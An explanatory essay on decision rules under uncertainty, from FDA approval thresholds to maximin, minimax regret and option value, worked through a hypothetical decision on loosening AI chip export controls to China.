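When analysts state the costs of errors in drug approval explicitly, the best standard of evidence varies by disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects a trial to have at most a 2.5 percent chance of making an ineffective drug look effective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the rate that would minimise expected harm to patients for each of 25 leading causes of death. By this measure, 2.5 percent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, where it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

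An earlier version by two of the three, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), explains how they priced the errors. They counted harm to health rather than money. The cost of rejecting an effective drug was the severity of the disease it would have treated, which they estimated from American data for 2010 as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

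Years lived with disability are weighted from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the terminal phase of cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519. The same formula, applied to the side effects of medical treatment in general, gave a cost of 0.07 for approving a useless drug, and this figure was used for every drug.

They then assumed that a new drug was as likely to work as not, and allowed for harm during the trial. Some participants take a useless drug with side effects, and every additional participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. Finally, they looked for the trial size and cut-off that together gave the lowest expected harm.

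| Disease | Cost of rejecting an effective drug | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs | Break-even probability that the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 0.91 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 0.88 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.42 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.42 |

The last column applies C/(C + L) to their costs. Approving a drug loosens a ban on its sale, so C is the cost of rejecting an effective drug, and L, the cost of approving a useless one, is 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, the regulator should keep a drug off the market only if it is at least 91 percent likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 42 percent, because a useless drug's side effects do more harm than an effective drug would prevent.

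The 27.9 percent rate is the share of ineffective drugs that would pass the trial. If half of all candidates work, about 22 percent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that pass would be ineffective. Nearly 99 percent of effective drugs would also pass, whereas trials at the conventional significance level are often designed to detect 80 percent.

The results depend on some crude assumptions. The model assigns the same side-effect cost, 0.07, to a toxic cancer drug and a mild diabetes pill. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest replacing this figure with data from a drug's earlier trials. The assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not matters just as much. If only one candidate in ten worked, the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size would fall from 27.9 percent to about 9 percent. A lenient standard could itself reduce the share of candidates that work by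 encouraging companies to submit weaker ones.

However, regulators do not have to start from even odds. Bayesian methods combine new data with prior probabilities, which the FDA's draft guidance treats as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses this approach and notes that designers of conventional trials also use prior information when they choose the sample size.

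Later researchers have modeled these costs in more detail. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long in which the best significance level depends on 14 features of a disease. These include whether patients have other treatments and whether a better drug is likely to come up for review soon.

### Inflated stakes

The drug calculation caps severity at 1, the value it assigns to death, so nobody can make a disease look arbitrarily severe. Even at that cap, a drug would need at least a 6.5 percent chance of working to be worth approving. The chip decision has no such cap on the harm from a rival's AI, and L may be as uncertain as p.

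Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing the stakes. Jeffrey illustrated this with Socrates, who urged people to seek knowledge even if they might never find it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, a 0.001 probability of finding it is enough to justify the search. Jeffrey saw the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists justifies a life of faith.

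In the chip example, an advocate of the restriction who concedes that p is only 0.01 can still win the argument by claiming that the harm is more than 2,000 instead of 100. Likewise, a chip company that concedes that p is 0.6 can win by claiming that sales are worth more than 60 instead of 20, perhaps by adding decades of Chinese dependence on American technology.

The most common way to inflate the stakes is probably to combine the probability of a moderate harm with the size of an extreme one. Suppose additional chips have a 20 percent chance of causing a harm of 50 and a 0.5 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 0.2 × 50 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15, which is less than the benefit of 20, so the government should loosen the restriction. An advocate who says that there is "about a 20 percent chance of harm" and then describes only the extreme case implies an expected harm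 of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Listing each harm with its own probability avoids this error. But if the chance of the extreme harm were 2 percent instead of 0.5, the expected harm would be 30 and the government should keep the restriction, and few people could defend one of those small probabilities over the other.

It is also a mistake to count harm that would happen anyway. If a Chinese developer without the additional chips would still build a dangerous system, but six months later, L should include only the harm from the system arriving six months earlier. Likewise, C should leave out revenue that Nvidia could earn by selling the same chips to someone else.

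Uncertainty about the size of the harm also tends to lower the threshold. For a given p, the expected-value rule uses the average of the possible harms. If the harm is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the average is 100 and the break-even probability stays at 0.2. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, the average is 505 and the break-even probability falls to about 0.04. The 1,000 estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so it needs the closest scrutiny.

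One way to provide that scrutiny is to work out what error costs would make a given policy the best one. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for the conventional drug trial. A 2.5 percent significance level with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug is optimal for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and roughly 17,500 patients, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied.

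The same method applies to people's positions on chips. An official who puts p at 0.05 and wants to keep the restriction must believe that the harm would be more than 20 times the benefit of selling. One who puts p at 0.5 and wants to loosen it must believe that the harm would be less than twice the benefit. Others can then ask whether the official accepts similar ratios elsewhere, for example in decisions about exporting machine tools or admitting foreign researchers. This check makes it harder to invent a ratio to justify a single decision, though a consistent ratio can still be wrong.

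Sometimes these checks narrow the estimates enough to decide. If p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and the harm is between 100 and 500, the expected harm is at least 30, which exceeds the benefit of 20. But if p could be as low as 0.1 and the harm as low as 50, the expected harm could be anywhere from 5 to 300. The government then needs either a defensible way to choose within those ranges or a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

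## How can one choose without a defensible probability?

Suppose officials can agree only that p, the probability that marginal compute matters, is between 0.05 and 0.4. The expected value of loosening is then 15 at the lower end and −20 at the upper end. The break-even probability of 0.2 is inside the range, so the expected-value rule gives no answer unless someone picks a value for p that the others have no reason to accept.

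Leaving a harm out of an analysis because nobody can quantify it has the same effect as setting its probability at zero, which is a very precise estimate and usually a bad one. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

Another response is to treat every state as equally likely. With two states, p is 0.5 and the government should keep the restriction. But if an analyst counts five separate reasons why marginal compute might not matter as five states, p falls to one in six. Loosening is then worth about 3.3, and the government should loosen. The recommendation has changed because the analyst divided the states differently, without any new evidence about chips.

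Decision theorists have proposed several rules that do not require a single probability. They can lead to different choices because each uses different parts of the payoff table.

### Guarding against the worst case

Under maximin, the chooser picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of loosening is −80 and the worst outcome of keeping the restriction is 0, so the government keeps it. The size of p makes no difference as long as the harm is possible.

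Tokson argues that when a new technology poses a nontrivial but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He argues that this favours regulating AI early over waiting to see what happens.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to maximin. Someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying, and the plane might crash, so a person who followed maximin would choose the dull job. Maximin has the same problem in the chip table if the benefit of loosening is 60 instead of 20. The expected value of loosening is then between 20 and 55 across the range of p, so everyone in the dispute would expect to gain from it. A government following maximin would still refuse, because the worst outcome is 60 − 100 = −40.

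Defenders of maximin can reply that they never meant it for such cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls's conditions, would use it only where people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He adds that those outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can veto a policy by imagining a disaster. The New York job seeker does not meet these conditions, because airlines' crash records provide reliable probabilities and the job seeker cares about getting the better job.

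The chip decision meets Gardiner's conditions only in part, because a probability range from 0.05 to 0.4 still provides some information, though poor. Someone who thinks that losing the AI lead would be permanent may consider that outcome unacceptable and the revenue trivial. Someone who expects the lead to shift back and forth for decades will reject both judgements. Applying Gardiner's conditions therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about whether losing the lead would be permanent.

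The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it tends to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions, but in some of them the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating it, so maximin adds nothing. The relevant exception here is Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

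Maximin also depends on how bad each column is regardless of policy, which the payoff table leaves out by setting the payoff of keeping at 0 in both columns. For example, marginal compute might not matter because China already has enough chips to be a serious threat, which would lower the United States' payoff by 90 under either policy. In that column, loosening would yield 20 − 90 = −70 and keeping would yield −90. The worst outcome would then be −80 for loosening and −90 for keeping, so a government following maximin would loosen the restriction, even though the effect of loosening is the same as before in both columns.

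The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism, in which the chooser puts a weight α on each option's best outcome and 1 − α on its worst. Loosening scores 20α − 80(1 − α) = 100α − 80, and keeping scores 0, so the government should loosen only if α is above 0.8. If α is 0, the rule is the same as maximin.

The weight α expresses how optimistic the chooser is, and no evidence about chips can show that it is wrong. But in this table it works like a probability. An official who declines to estimate p but sets α at 0.9 will act like one who puts p at 0.1. With more than two states, the rule also leaves out every outcome between a policy's best and worst. A policy that does well in 99 states out of 100 may score no better than one that does well in only one.

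### Using the range of probabilities

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule that uses the range. The chooser calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value of loosening is −20, at p = 0.4, and keeping always yields 0, so the government keeps the restriction. If new evidence lowered the top of the range to 0.15, the lowest expected value of loosening would be 5, and the government would loosen. Under plain maximin, it would keep the restriction however far the range fell.

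In this table, the rule's choice depends only on whether the top of the range is above 0.2, so the government would make the same decision if the range ran from 0.35 to 0.4. This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are plausible, since one expert who estimates 0.25 outweighs any number who estimate 0.01. However, officials can at least ask that expert to defend the estimate, which they can't usefully do with someone's level of optimism.

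### Minimising regret

Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the chooser picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 80 for loosening and 20 for keeping, so the government keeps the restriction. The background cost of 90 does not affect this choice, because it lowers both payoffs in a column equally. Manski favours this rule on the grounds that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best one however things turn out.

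With only two states, the rule compares L with C and does not use the range of p, so the government acts as if p were 0.5. Officials who trust the range can instead treat each value of p in it as a state. Dominitz and Manski (2026) do this in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* for a clinician who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, and who knows only a range for the probability of illness.

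In the chip example, if p is 0.4, loosening is worse than keeping by 20 on average. If p is 0.05, keeping is worse than loosening by 15. Since 20 is slightly more than 15, the government should keep the restriction. This is the same as checking whether the midpoint of the range, here 0.225, is above the break-even probability. If the top of the range fell to 0.3, the midpoint would be 0.175 and the government should loosen, whereas under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule it would still keep the restriction.

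| Rule | Score for loosening | Score for keeping | The government should loosen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | −80 | 0 | the harm is no larger than the benefit |
| **Hurwicz** | 100α − 80 | 0 | α is above 0.8 |
| **Lowest expected value over the range** | −20 | 0 | the top of the range is below 0.2 |
| **Minimax regret, two states** | 80 (lower is better) | 20 | L is smaller than C |
| **Minimax regret over the range** | 20 (lower is better) | 15 | the midpoint of the range is below 0.2 |

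A common complaint about minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose officials add the option of selling the more advanced Blackwell chips, which would yield 100 if marginal compute does not matter and −400 if it does. Keeping the restriction now has a maximum regret of 100, because selling Blackwells might have yielded 100. Selling only H200s has a maximum regret of 80, and selling Blackwells has one of 400. The rule therefore favors selling H200s, although it favored keeping the restriction before the Blackwell option was added.

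The usual reply is that regret measures the distance from the best achievable outcome, so it should change when more becomes achievable. That is reasonable if the government could really license Blackwells, but less convincing if someone lists them only to make H200s look like a moderate choice. Officials can guard against this by agreeing on the options before calculating regrets, and by checking whether the answer changes when they drop an option nobody wants.

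### Loosening part of the restriction

So far the government has had to loosen the whole restriction or none of it. Suppose instead that it can loosen a share d, for example by licensing that share of the chips that Chinese companies want, and that the benefits and the harm are both proportional to d. If marginal compute matters, the regret is dL = 80d. If it does not, the government has given up the benefits of the remaining share, and the regret is (1 − d)C = 20(1 − d). As d rises, one regret grows and the other shrinks, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal:

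dL = (1 − d)C.

Solving for d gives C/(C + L) = 20/100 = 0.2. By licensing a fifth of the chips, the government limits its maximum regret to 0.2 × 80 = 16, compared with 20 for keeping the whole restriction and 80 for removing it.

If officials use the range of p, the two regrets are 20d and 15(1 − d). They are equal when d is about 0.43, where the maximum regret is about 8.6. The government would license more than twice as many chips because the range rules out the most pessimistic probabilities.

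People who maximise expected value would license every chip at p = 0.1, because each additional one adds expected value, and none at p = 0.3. They would split the decision like this only if welfare fell more than proportionally as losses grew, much as a cautious investor holds both shares and bonds.

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates the case for splitting with an invented disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everybody or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski accepts that people could reasonably defend either policy. But splitting has a further advantage if the disease arrives in two waves, because the first wave reveals which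 treatment works and the health agency can then save everyone in the second.

He applies the same reasoning to a school district considering a summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. The district knows that its current pupils complete 2.7 of the four years on average, but the average for pupils who take the programme could be anything from 0 to 4. Under minimax regret, the district assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 percent, of pupils to the programme. As each year's results narrow the range, the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent.

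Chips differ from medicines and summer programmes because their effects spread beyond the recipient. A patient who takes the wrong treatment for x-pox does not make other patients sicker, but a Chinese company that buys chips can rent them to others, and rivals can distil the models it trains. Manski recognises this limit for carbon emissions, because a government could impose different rules on different emitters but they would all share one climate.

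The harm may also not be proportional to the number of chips licensed. Suppose it occurs in full once China receives a tenth of the chips. Licensing a fifth would then bring the whole harm of 100 for a benefit of only 4, which is worse than licensing everything. This is realistic if Harithas is right that one well-supplied laboratory could be enough. A fifth of the nearly 900,000 chips that the administration had approved by May 2026 is about 180,000, and the largest American training runs he considered used about 100,000. Officials could stay below the threshold if they knew where it was, but if it could be anywhere, even a small shipment might cause the full harm, and minimax regret would favour keeping the whole restriction.

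Effects that outlast the policy are a further problem. The two-wave argument works because the agency can switch treatments before the second wave. If the government learns that the first shipments were a mistake, it can stop issuing licences, but the chips and the models trained on them remain in China. L must therefore include the later harm. If that raised L from 80 to 380, the best share would fall from 20 percent to 5 percent. If the evidence arrived only after most of the harm was done, splitting would also lose much of its value as an experiment.

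Even without these problems, the drawbacks of splitting can outweigh its benefits. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes an exception for large fixed costs. A partial system of inspections and certificates might have a fixed cost that the government avoids by keeping the ban. In the invented example, a fixed cost above 4 would be too much, because it would raise the maximum regret from 16 to more than 20. He makes another exception for ethical objections, such as the view that a government should treat identical applicants identically. A quota that applies equally to every buyer avoids that objection, but licensing some companies and refusing others like them does not.

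### Testing policies across many models

The payoff table has two states, but a real policy may depend on dozens of uncertain relationships. Robert Lempert and others developed robust decision making at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to handle such uncertainty. Analysts collect plausible models, simulate each policy in each model and look for the conditions under which each fails. Officials can then redesign a policy to cope with those conditions. They may still have to judge how likely the conditions are, but that is a narrower question than how likely the harm is overall.

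In their climate study, for example, Rennels and colleagues built 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. Each model supplied one candidate policy and one possible world. They tested every policy in every world, for a total of 10,000 combinations.

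The policy with the smallest maximum regret brings net CO₂ emissions to zero by 2050, sooner than about four-fifths of the candidate policies. Across the 100 worlds, peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas across all the combinations it reaches 5°C. The policies designed for the most optimistic emissions projection have large regrets if that projection is wrong.

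Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximises average welfare when every world is equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later, and they attribute the difference to the shift from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret. Another of their results casts doubt on that explanation, because the candidate with the smallest average regret, like the one with the smallest maximum regret, reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, since the best achievable welfare in each world is fixed. The same criterion therefore led to two policies that reach zero nearly 30 years apart. Part of that difference probably arises because the researchers picked the average-regret policy from the list of 100 but were free to design the welfare-maximising policy from scratch.

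The study's five damage estimates differ greatly, but its two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same model and differ mainly in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon than people emit. The study may therefore understate how much a government could regret cutting emissions too fast. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few usable cost models.

A similar study of chip exports could test a ban, a quota and free sale under every combination of fast or slow algorithmic progress, strong or weak substitution between chips and researchers, and fast or slow growth in Chinese chip production. A ban would probably do worst if additional chips add little and controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. A quota might fail if it allows just enough chips for one laboratory to reach the frontier. Free sale looks most dangerous if AI research compounds and a shortage of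 chips is holding Chinese developers back. Officials would then know what evidence to look for. But an analyst who included ten models of the harm and only one of the lost sales would have decided the result in advance.

### Surprises outside the list

All these methods start from a list of possible states, which someone has to choose. Under minimax regret, adding a far-fetched state can change the decision, but leaving it out treats it as impossible. Dominitz and Manski propose instead giving each state a degree of membership between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). The chooser multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership and then applies minimax regret.

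Suppose the state in which marginal compute does not matter has a membership of 1, and the state in which it matters has a membership of m. The weighted regret is 80m for loosening the restrictions and 20 for keeping them, so the government should loosen them if m is below 0.25. A sceptic could say that membership is just probability with a different name. Memberships of 0.25 and 1 are in the same ratio as probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so with two states the rule gives the same answer as the break-even rule.

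Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another, but degrees of membership can change independently. This difference matters when the list of states gets longer. If an analyst splits the harmless state into five versions, each with a membership of 1, the largest weighted regret from keeping the restriction is still 20. Under the rule that treats every state as equally likely, the same split would give the harmless state more weight.

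The method does not work with maximin. If every payoff is positive and one state has a membership of 0, every option gets its worst score, 0, in that state. All the options then tie because of a state that Dominitz and Manski have defined as impossible.

Their more original suggestion concerns states of the world that nobody has thought to list. Their example is a well-known economic study that depicted the US Federal Reserve as weighing three models of the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of those models in 1960, but the study gave each of the two a starting probability of 0.01. In 2022, someone listing the possible effects of chip controls might not have thought of a Chinese developer building a competitive model on chips designed to comply with the controls, as DeepSeek later did.

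Dominitz and Manski add one more state to stand for all such surprises. Nobody knows the payoffs in it, so the chooser only sets limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another. Suppose m is 0.1. The weighted regret is then 8 for loosening and 20 for keeping, so the government would loosen. Now add a surprise state, also with a membership of 0.1, in which loosening could be worse than keeping by as much as 500. The weighted regret of loosening rises to 50, and the government should keep the restriction. A limit below 200 would not have changed the decision.

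They show that if unpleasant surprises come mainly from one option, this reasoning yields a version of the precautionary principle, which favours caution in the face of uncertain harm. But a restriction can also have unforeseen consequences. If keeping it could turn out as much as 600 worse than loosening, its weighted regret would be 60, and the government should loosen after all. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to assign a degree of membership to a state they cannot describe. They plan to ask real decision makers to assign such degrees and to find out how those decision makers would use them.

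## When is it worth waiting to learn?

Licensing some of the chips is one compromise between loosening a restriction and keeping it. Another is to keep the restriction for now and decide again when officials know more. The order matters because a government that holds chips back now can still allow their sale next year, but it can't recall chips that have already been sold.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in another paper, showed that conservation decisions should take into account whether a choice can be undone. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the problem as a choice between developing a tract of wild land now and leaving it alone for a period. Nobody can undo the development, and by the end of that period people will know more about what the wild land is worth. An ordinary cost-benefit test, which compares the expected benefits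 of developing and preserving the land, undervalues preservation because it leaves out the chance to make a better-informed decision later.

### The two-period example

Suppose officials in the invented chip example agree that p is 0.15. With a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and a possible harm of 100, loosening now is worth 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 5, so it passes the ordinary test.

Now suppose the government will learn by the end of the first period whether marginal compute matters, whatever it does in the meantime. If it waits, it gives up the first period's benefit. It then loosens if the chips prove harmless and keeps the restriction if they don't.

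| | Chips are harmless (85%) | Chips are harmful (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loosen now** | 20 | −80 | 5 |
| **Keep for good** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait, then decide** | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |

Waiting is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, which is more than loosening now, even though loosening now passes the ordinary test. By waiting, the government gives up a certain benefit of 10 but has a 15 percent chance of avoiding a net loss of 90, which is the harm of 100 minus the second period's benefit. The expected loss avoided is 13.5, or 3.5 more than the benefit given up.

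For other values of p, loosening now beats waiting if

20 − 100p > 10(1 − p),

which means that p must be below 1/9, or about 0.11. Without the prospect of learning, the break-even probability was 0.2. Between 0.11 and 0.2, a government that ignores what it is about to learn will loosen too early. Above 0.2 it would keep the restriction for the first period anyway.

Fisher and Hanemann's proof depends on whether the government chooses before or after it learns which state it is in. If it learns first, it can pick the best policy for each state, and the value of waiting is the average of those best results. If it doesn't, it must pick one policy for both states. The average of the best results is never lower than the best average a single policy can achieve, so the prospect of learning can make waiting more attractive but never less. It doesn't change the value of loosening now, because loosening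 now leaves no later decision to improve.

### Two meanings of "option value"

Economists measure the value of keeping an option open in two ways that are easy to confuse. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference.

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the value of what the government may learn later, given that it hasn't taken the irreversible step. It equals the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning. In the example, a government that waited and learned nothing would face a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15 in the second period, so it would keep the restriction and get 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.5 − 0 = 8.5.

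Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the other measure for business investments. It compares the best the government can do if it may wait and learn with the best it can do if it must choose now or never. Here the Dixit–Pindyck option value is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

Waiting is better by both measures. The 8.5 is more than the 5 that loosening now is worth. The 3.5 already has that 5 subtracted, so officials should compare it with zero. An official who loosened the restriction because 3.5 is less than 5 would be subtracting the value of loosening twice.

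The quasi-option value can also mislead on its own. Suppose that loosening in the second period would cause a harm of only 20, because the chips would be out of date by then. A government that waited and learned nothing could then loosen and expect 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 7, which Traeger calls the simple option value. Waiting with learning is still worth 8.5, so the quasi-option value falls to 1.5. That is less than 5, but waiting is still better because the two values add up to 8.5.

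Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes another way to think of quasi-option value, as a tax on acting early. In the original example without learning, the first period's benefit must exceed 5 to justify loosening now, because the second period's benefit falls 5 short of the expected harm. With learning, it must exceed the 13.5 that waiting is expected to save. A tax of 8.5 on loosening in the first period, the difference between the two thresholds, would lead an official who knew nothing about option value to make the right choice.

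If the government would otherwise have loosened the restriction and gained 5, learning the truth improves its position by only 3.5, so it should spend at most 3.5 on a review that would settle the question. Neither option value measures this value of information. Fisher and Hanemann show that the quasi-option value is always at least as large.

The option value can still be small compared with the other benefits at stake. In the 1970s, researchers in the Mexican state of Jalisco found a perennial wild relative of maize that is immune to several major viruses. Fisher and Hanemann used the plant in a partly hypothetical calculation. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving its habitat would benefit agriculture at all. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion a year from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value was about $0.3 billion, so the government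 should develop at once only if the immediate benefits exceeded that amount.

### How good the information has to be

So far we have assumed that the government is certain to learn the truth. Suppose instead that it learns the truth with probability q and otherwise learns nothing. If it learns nothing, it keeps the restriction, so waiting is worth 8.5q. This exceeds 5 only if q is above 5/8.5, or about 59 percent.

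A study that may give the wrong answer has to meet a higher standard. If it is right nine times in ten in either state, waiting for it is worth

0.85 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.15 × 0.1 × 90 = 6.3.

The second term is the expected loss from loosening after the study has wrongly cleared the chips. If the study is right only 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 4.1, and the government should loosen now. The study has to be right about 84 percent of the time to justify waiting.

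Loosening in the second period is worthwhile only if p is then below 0.1. A study that could at best lower p from 0.15 to 0.12 and at worst raise it to 0.18 would therefore be of no use, because the government would keep the restriction in both cases. Graham-Tomasi points out that the same is true of development, where the prospect of learning affects today's choice only if the new information could show that choice to be wrong.

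Delay may also forfeit more of the benefits than it does in the example. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 1, while waiting to see how the project will turn out is worth 1.5 before discounting. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the delay reduces that value by less than a third. Chips lose value quickly. If the benefits of selling H200s were 15 in the first period and 5 in the second, loosening now would still be worth 5, but waiting would be worth only 0.85 × 5 = 4.25.

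These conditions are hard to meet for chips. The effect of a shipment is so hard to isolate that a 59 percent chance of settling the question before the next generation of chips arrives would be optimistic. Partial answers may come sooner, because an American company could run the constant-compute test of AI research without any chip sales. The ban proposed in the AI Overwatch Act would give researchers time for such work, but the option argument supports the ban only if somebody does the work. Supporters who already think the expected harm exceeds the benefits don't need the option argument.

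### Choices of degree

The proof covers a choice between developing all of the land and none of it. A government can also license some of the chips, which complicates the argument.

Part of the problem is how to define quasi-option value. When the choice is all-or-nothing, the gain from learning equals the tax that would lead an uninformed official to the right decision. If the official is instead choosing how many licences to grant, they need to know how much to add to the cost of each extra licence, which is different from the total gain. According to Graham-Tomasi, Hanemann concluded in 1983 that quasi-option value is not well defined in this second case. Graham-Tomasi prefers to keep both concepts and call the amount added per licence a quasi-option tax.

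Graham-Tomasi proves that the prospect of learning still favours less development now if early development affects the later decision only by limiting it. But the effect can change direction if, for example, chips already sold also change how much harm the next shipment does.

Suppose the government licenses a share d of the chips demanded in each period. The benefit in each period is 20d − 10d², so licensing every chip brings 10, and each additional licence adds less than the one before. Marginal compute has an even chance of mattering, and if it does, the harm is 10 times the square of the total licensed over both periods. The government can stop licensing more chips after the first period but can't recall those already sold.

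If it will learn nothing, it should license the same share in each period. The expected value is

2(20d − 10d²) − 0.5 × 10 × (2d)² = 40d − 40d²,

which is highest when d is 0.5. If it will learn the truth after the first period, it should start by licensing 0.6. It should then license everything if the chips are harmless and 0.2 if they are harmful. The prospect of learning makes the government bolder in the first period, because it can respond to bad news by cutting later sales, and the harm falls steeply when it does.

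In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition that separates these cases. It depends on how the later loss from loosening a little more now varies with the government's later value of p. In the all-or-nothing example, the loss from having already loosened is zero if p is later below 0.1, and 100p − 10 if it is higher. The prospect of learning spreads the possible later values of p towards 0 and 1. Because the loss line bends upwards, this spread raises the average loss, so the prospect of learning favours caution. In the example with shares, the loss rises less and less steeply as p increases, because the government would cut later sales further, so the same spread lowers the average loss.

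Whether the prospect of learning justifies more caution can also depend on people's attitudes to risk. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a model in which consumption today adds to a possible harm tomorrow. They found that better information in the future justifies more caution today only if people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a common family of utility functions, this means relative risk aversion must be below 1. At exactly 1, a person gains equally from each 1 percent rise in consumption, however rich they are. Many economic studies assume a value above 1, in which case the prospect of learning would justify less caution in this model.

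"We will know more later" is a sound argument for keeping a restriction if loosening it is a single, irreversible step, but a much weaker one if the government can loosen it a little and adjust.

### Loosening gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to a new technology that many industries could adopt, with AI as the main example. In the model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If it does, each industry using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how advanced that technology is, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

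Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but it grows more confident as time passes without one. If the initial probability is μ₀ and a disaster, if there is to be one, arrives at a rate of λ per year, the probability after t quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt)).

An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it. Industries with the least potential for damage should adopt it first.

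In the numerical example, a disaster has a 20 percent probability and would take 20 years to arrive on average. The damage would be between one and five times an industry's output, and half the industries would be unable to switch back to the old technology, which improves by 2 percent a year. Future output is discounted at 4 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas to two growth rates for the new technology.

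| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of industries using the technology, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Faster growth slows adoption because it makes the possible damage grow faster too. It also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of that value. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

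The long delays arise partly because the two technologies are equally productive in year 0, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does, so holding back never slows learning. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

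Their model is not about exports, but it suggests licensing the least dangerous uses of chips first and adding others as years pass without apparent harm. Those years are weaker evidence of safety if the harm would be slow to appear. If a disaster would take 100 years to arrive on average rather than 20, two decades without one would reduce its probability only from 20 to 17 percent. Military and intelligence uses of chips would also be secret, so a government could go years without noticing harm already under way.

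### When the only way to learn is to act

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only way to address the risks of AI is "to ship product and learn". If he is right, nobody learns anything by waiting, so there is no reason to wait in order to learn.

Whether he is right depends on what is uncertain. Graham-Tomasi compares logging a wilderness with exploring it for oil or gas. Cutting down trees that foresters have already counted reveals little about the value of leaving the forest alone. Exploration reveals whether further development is worthwhile, so the usual conclusion that less early development is better may not hold in that case.

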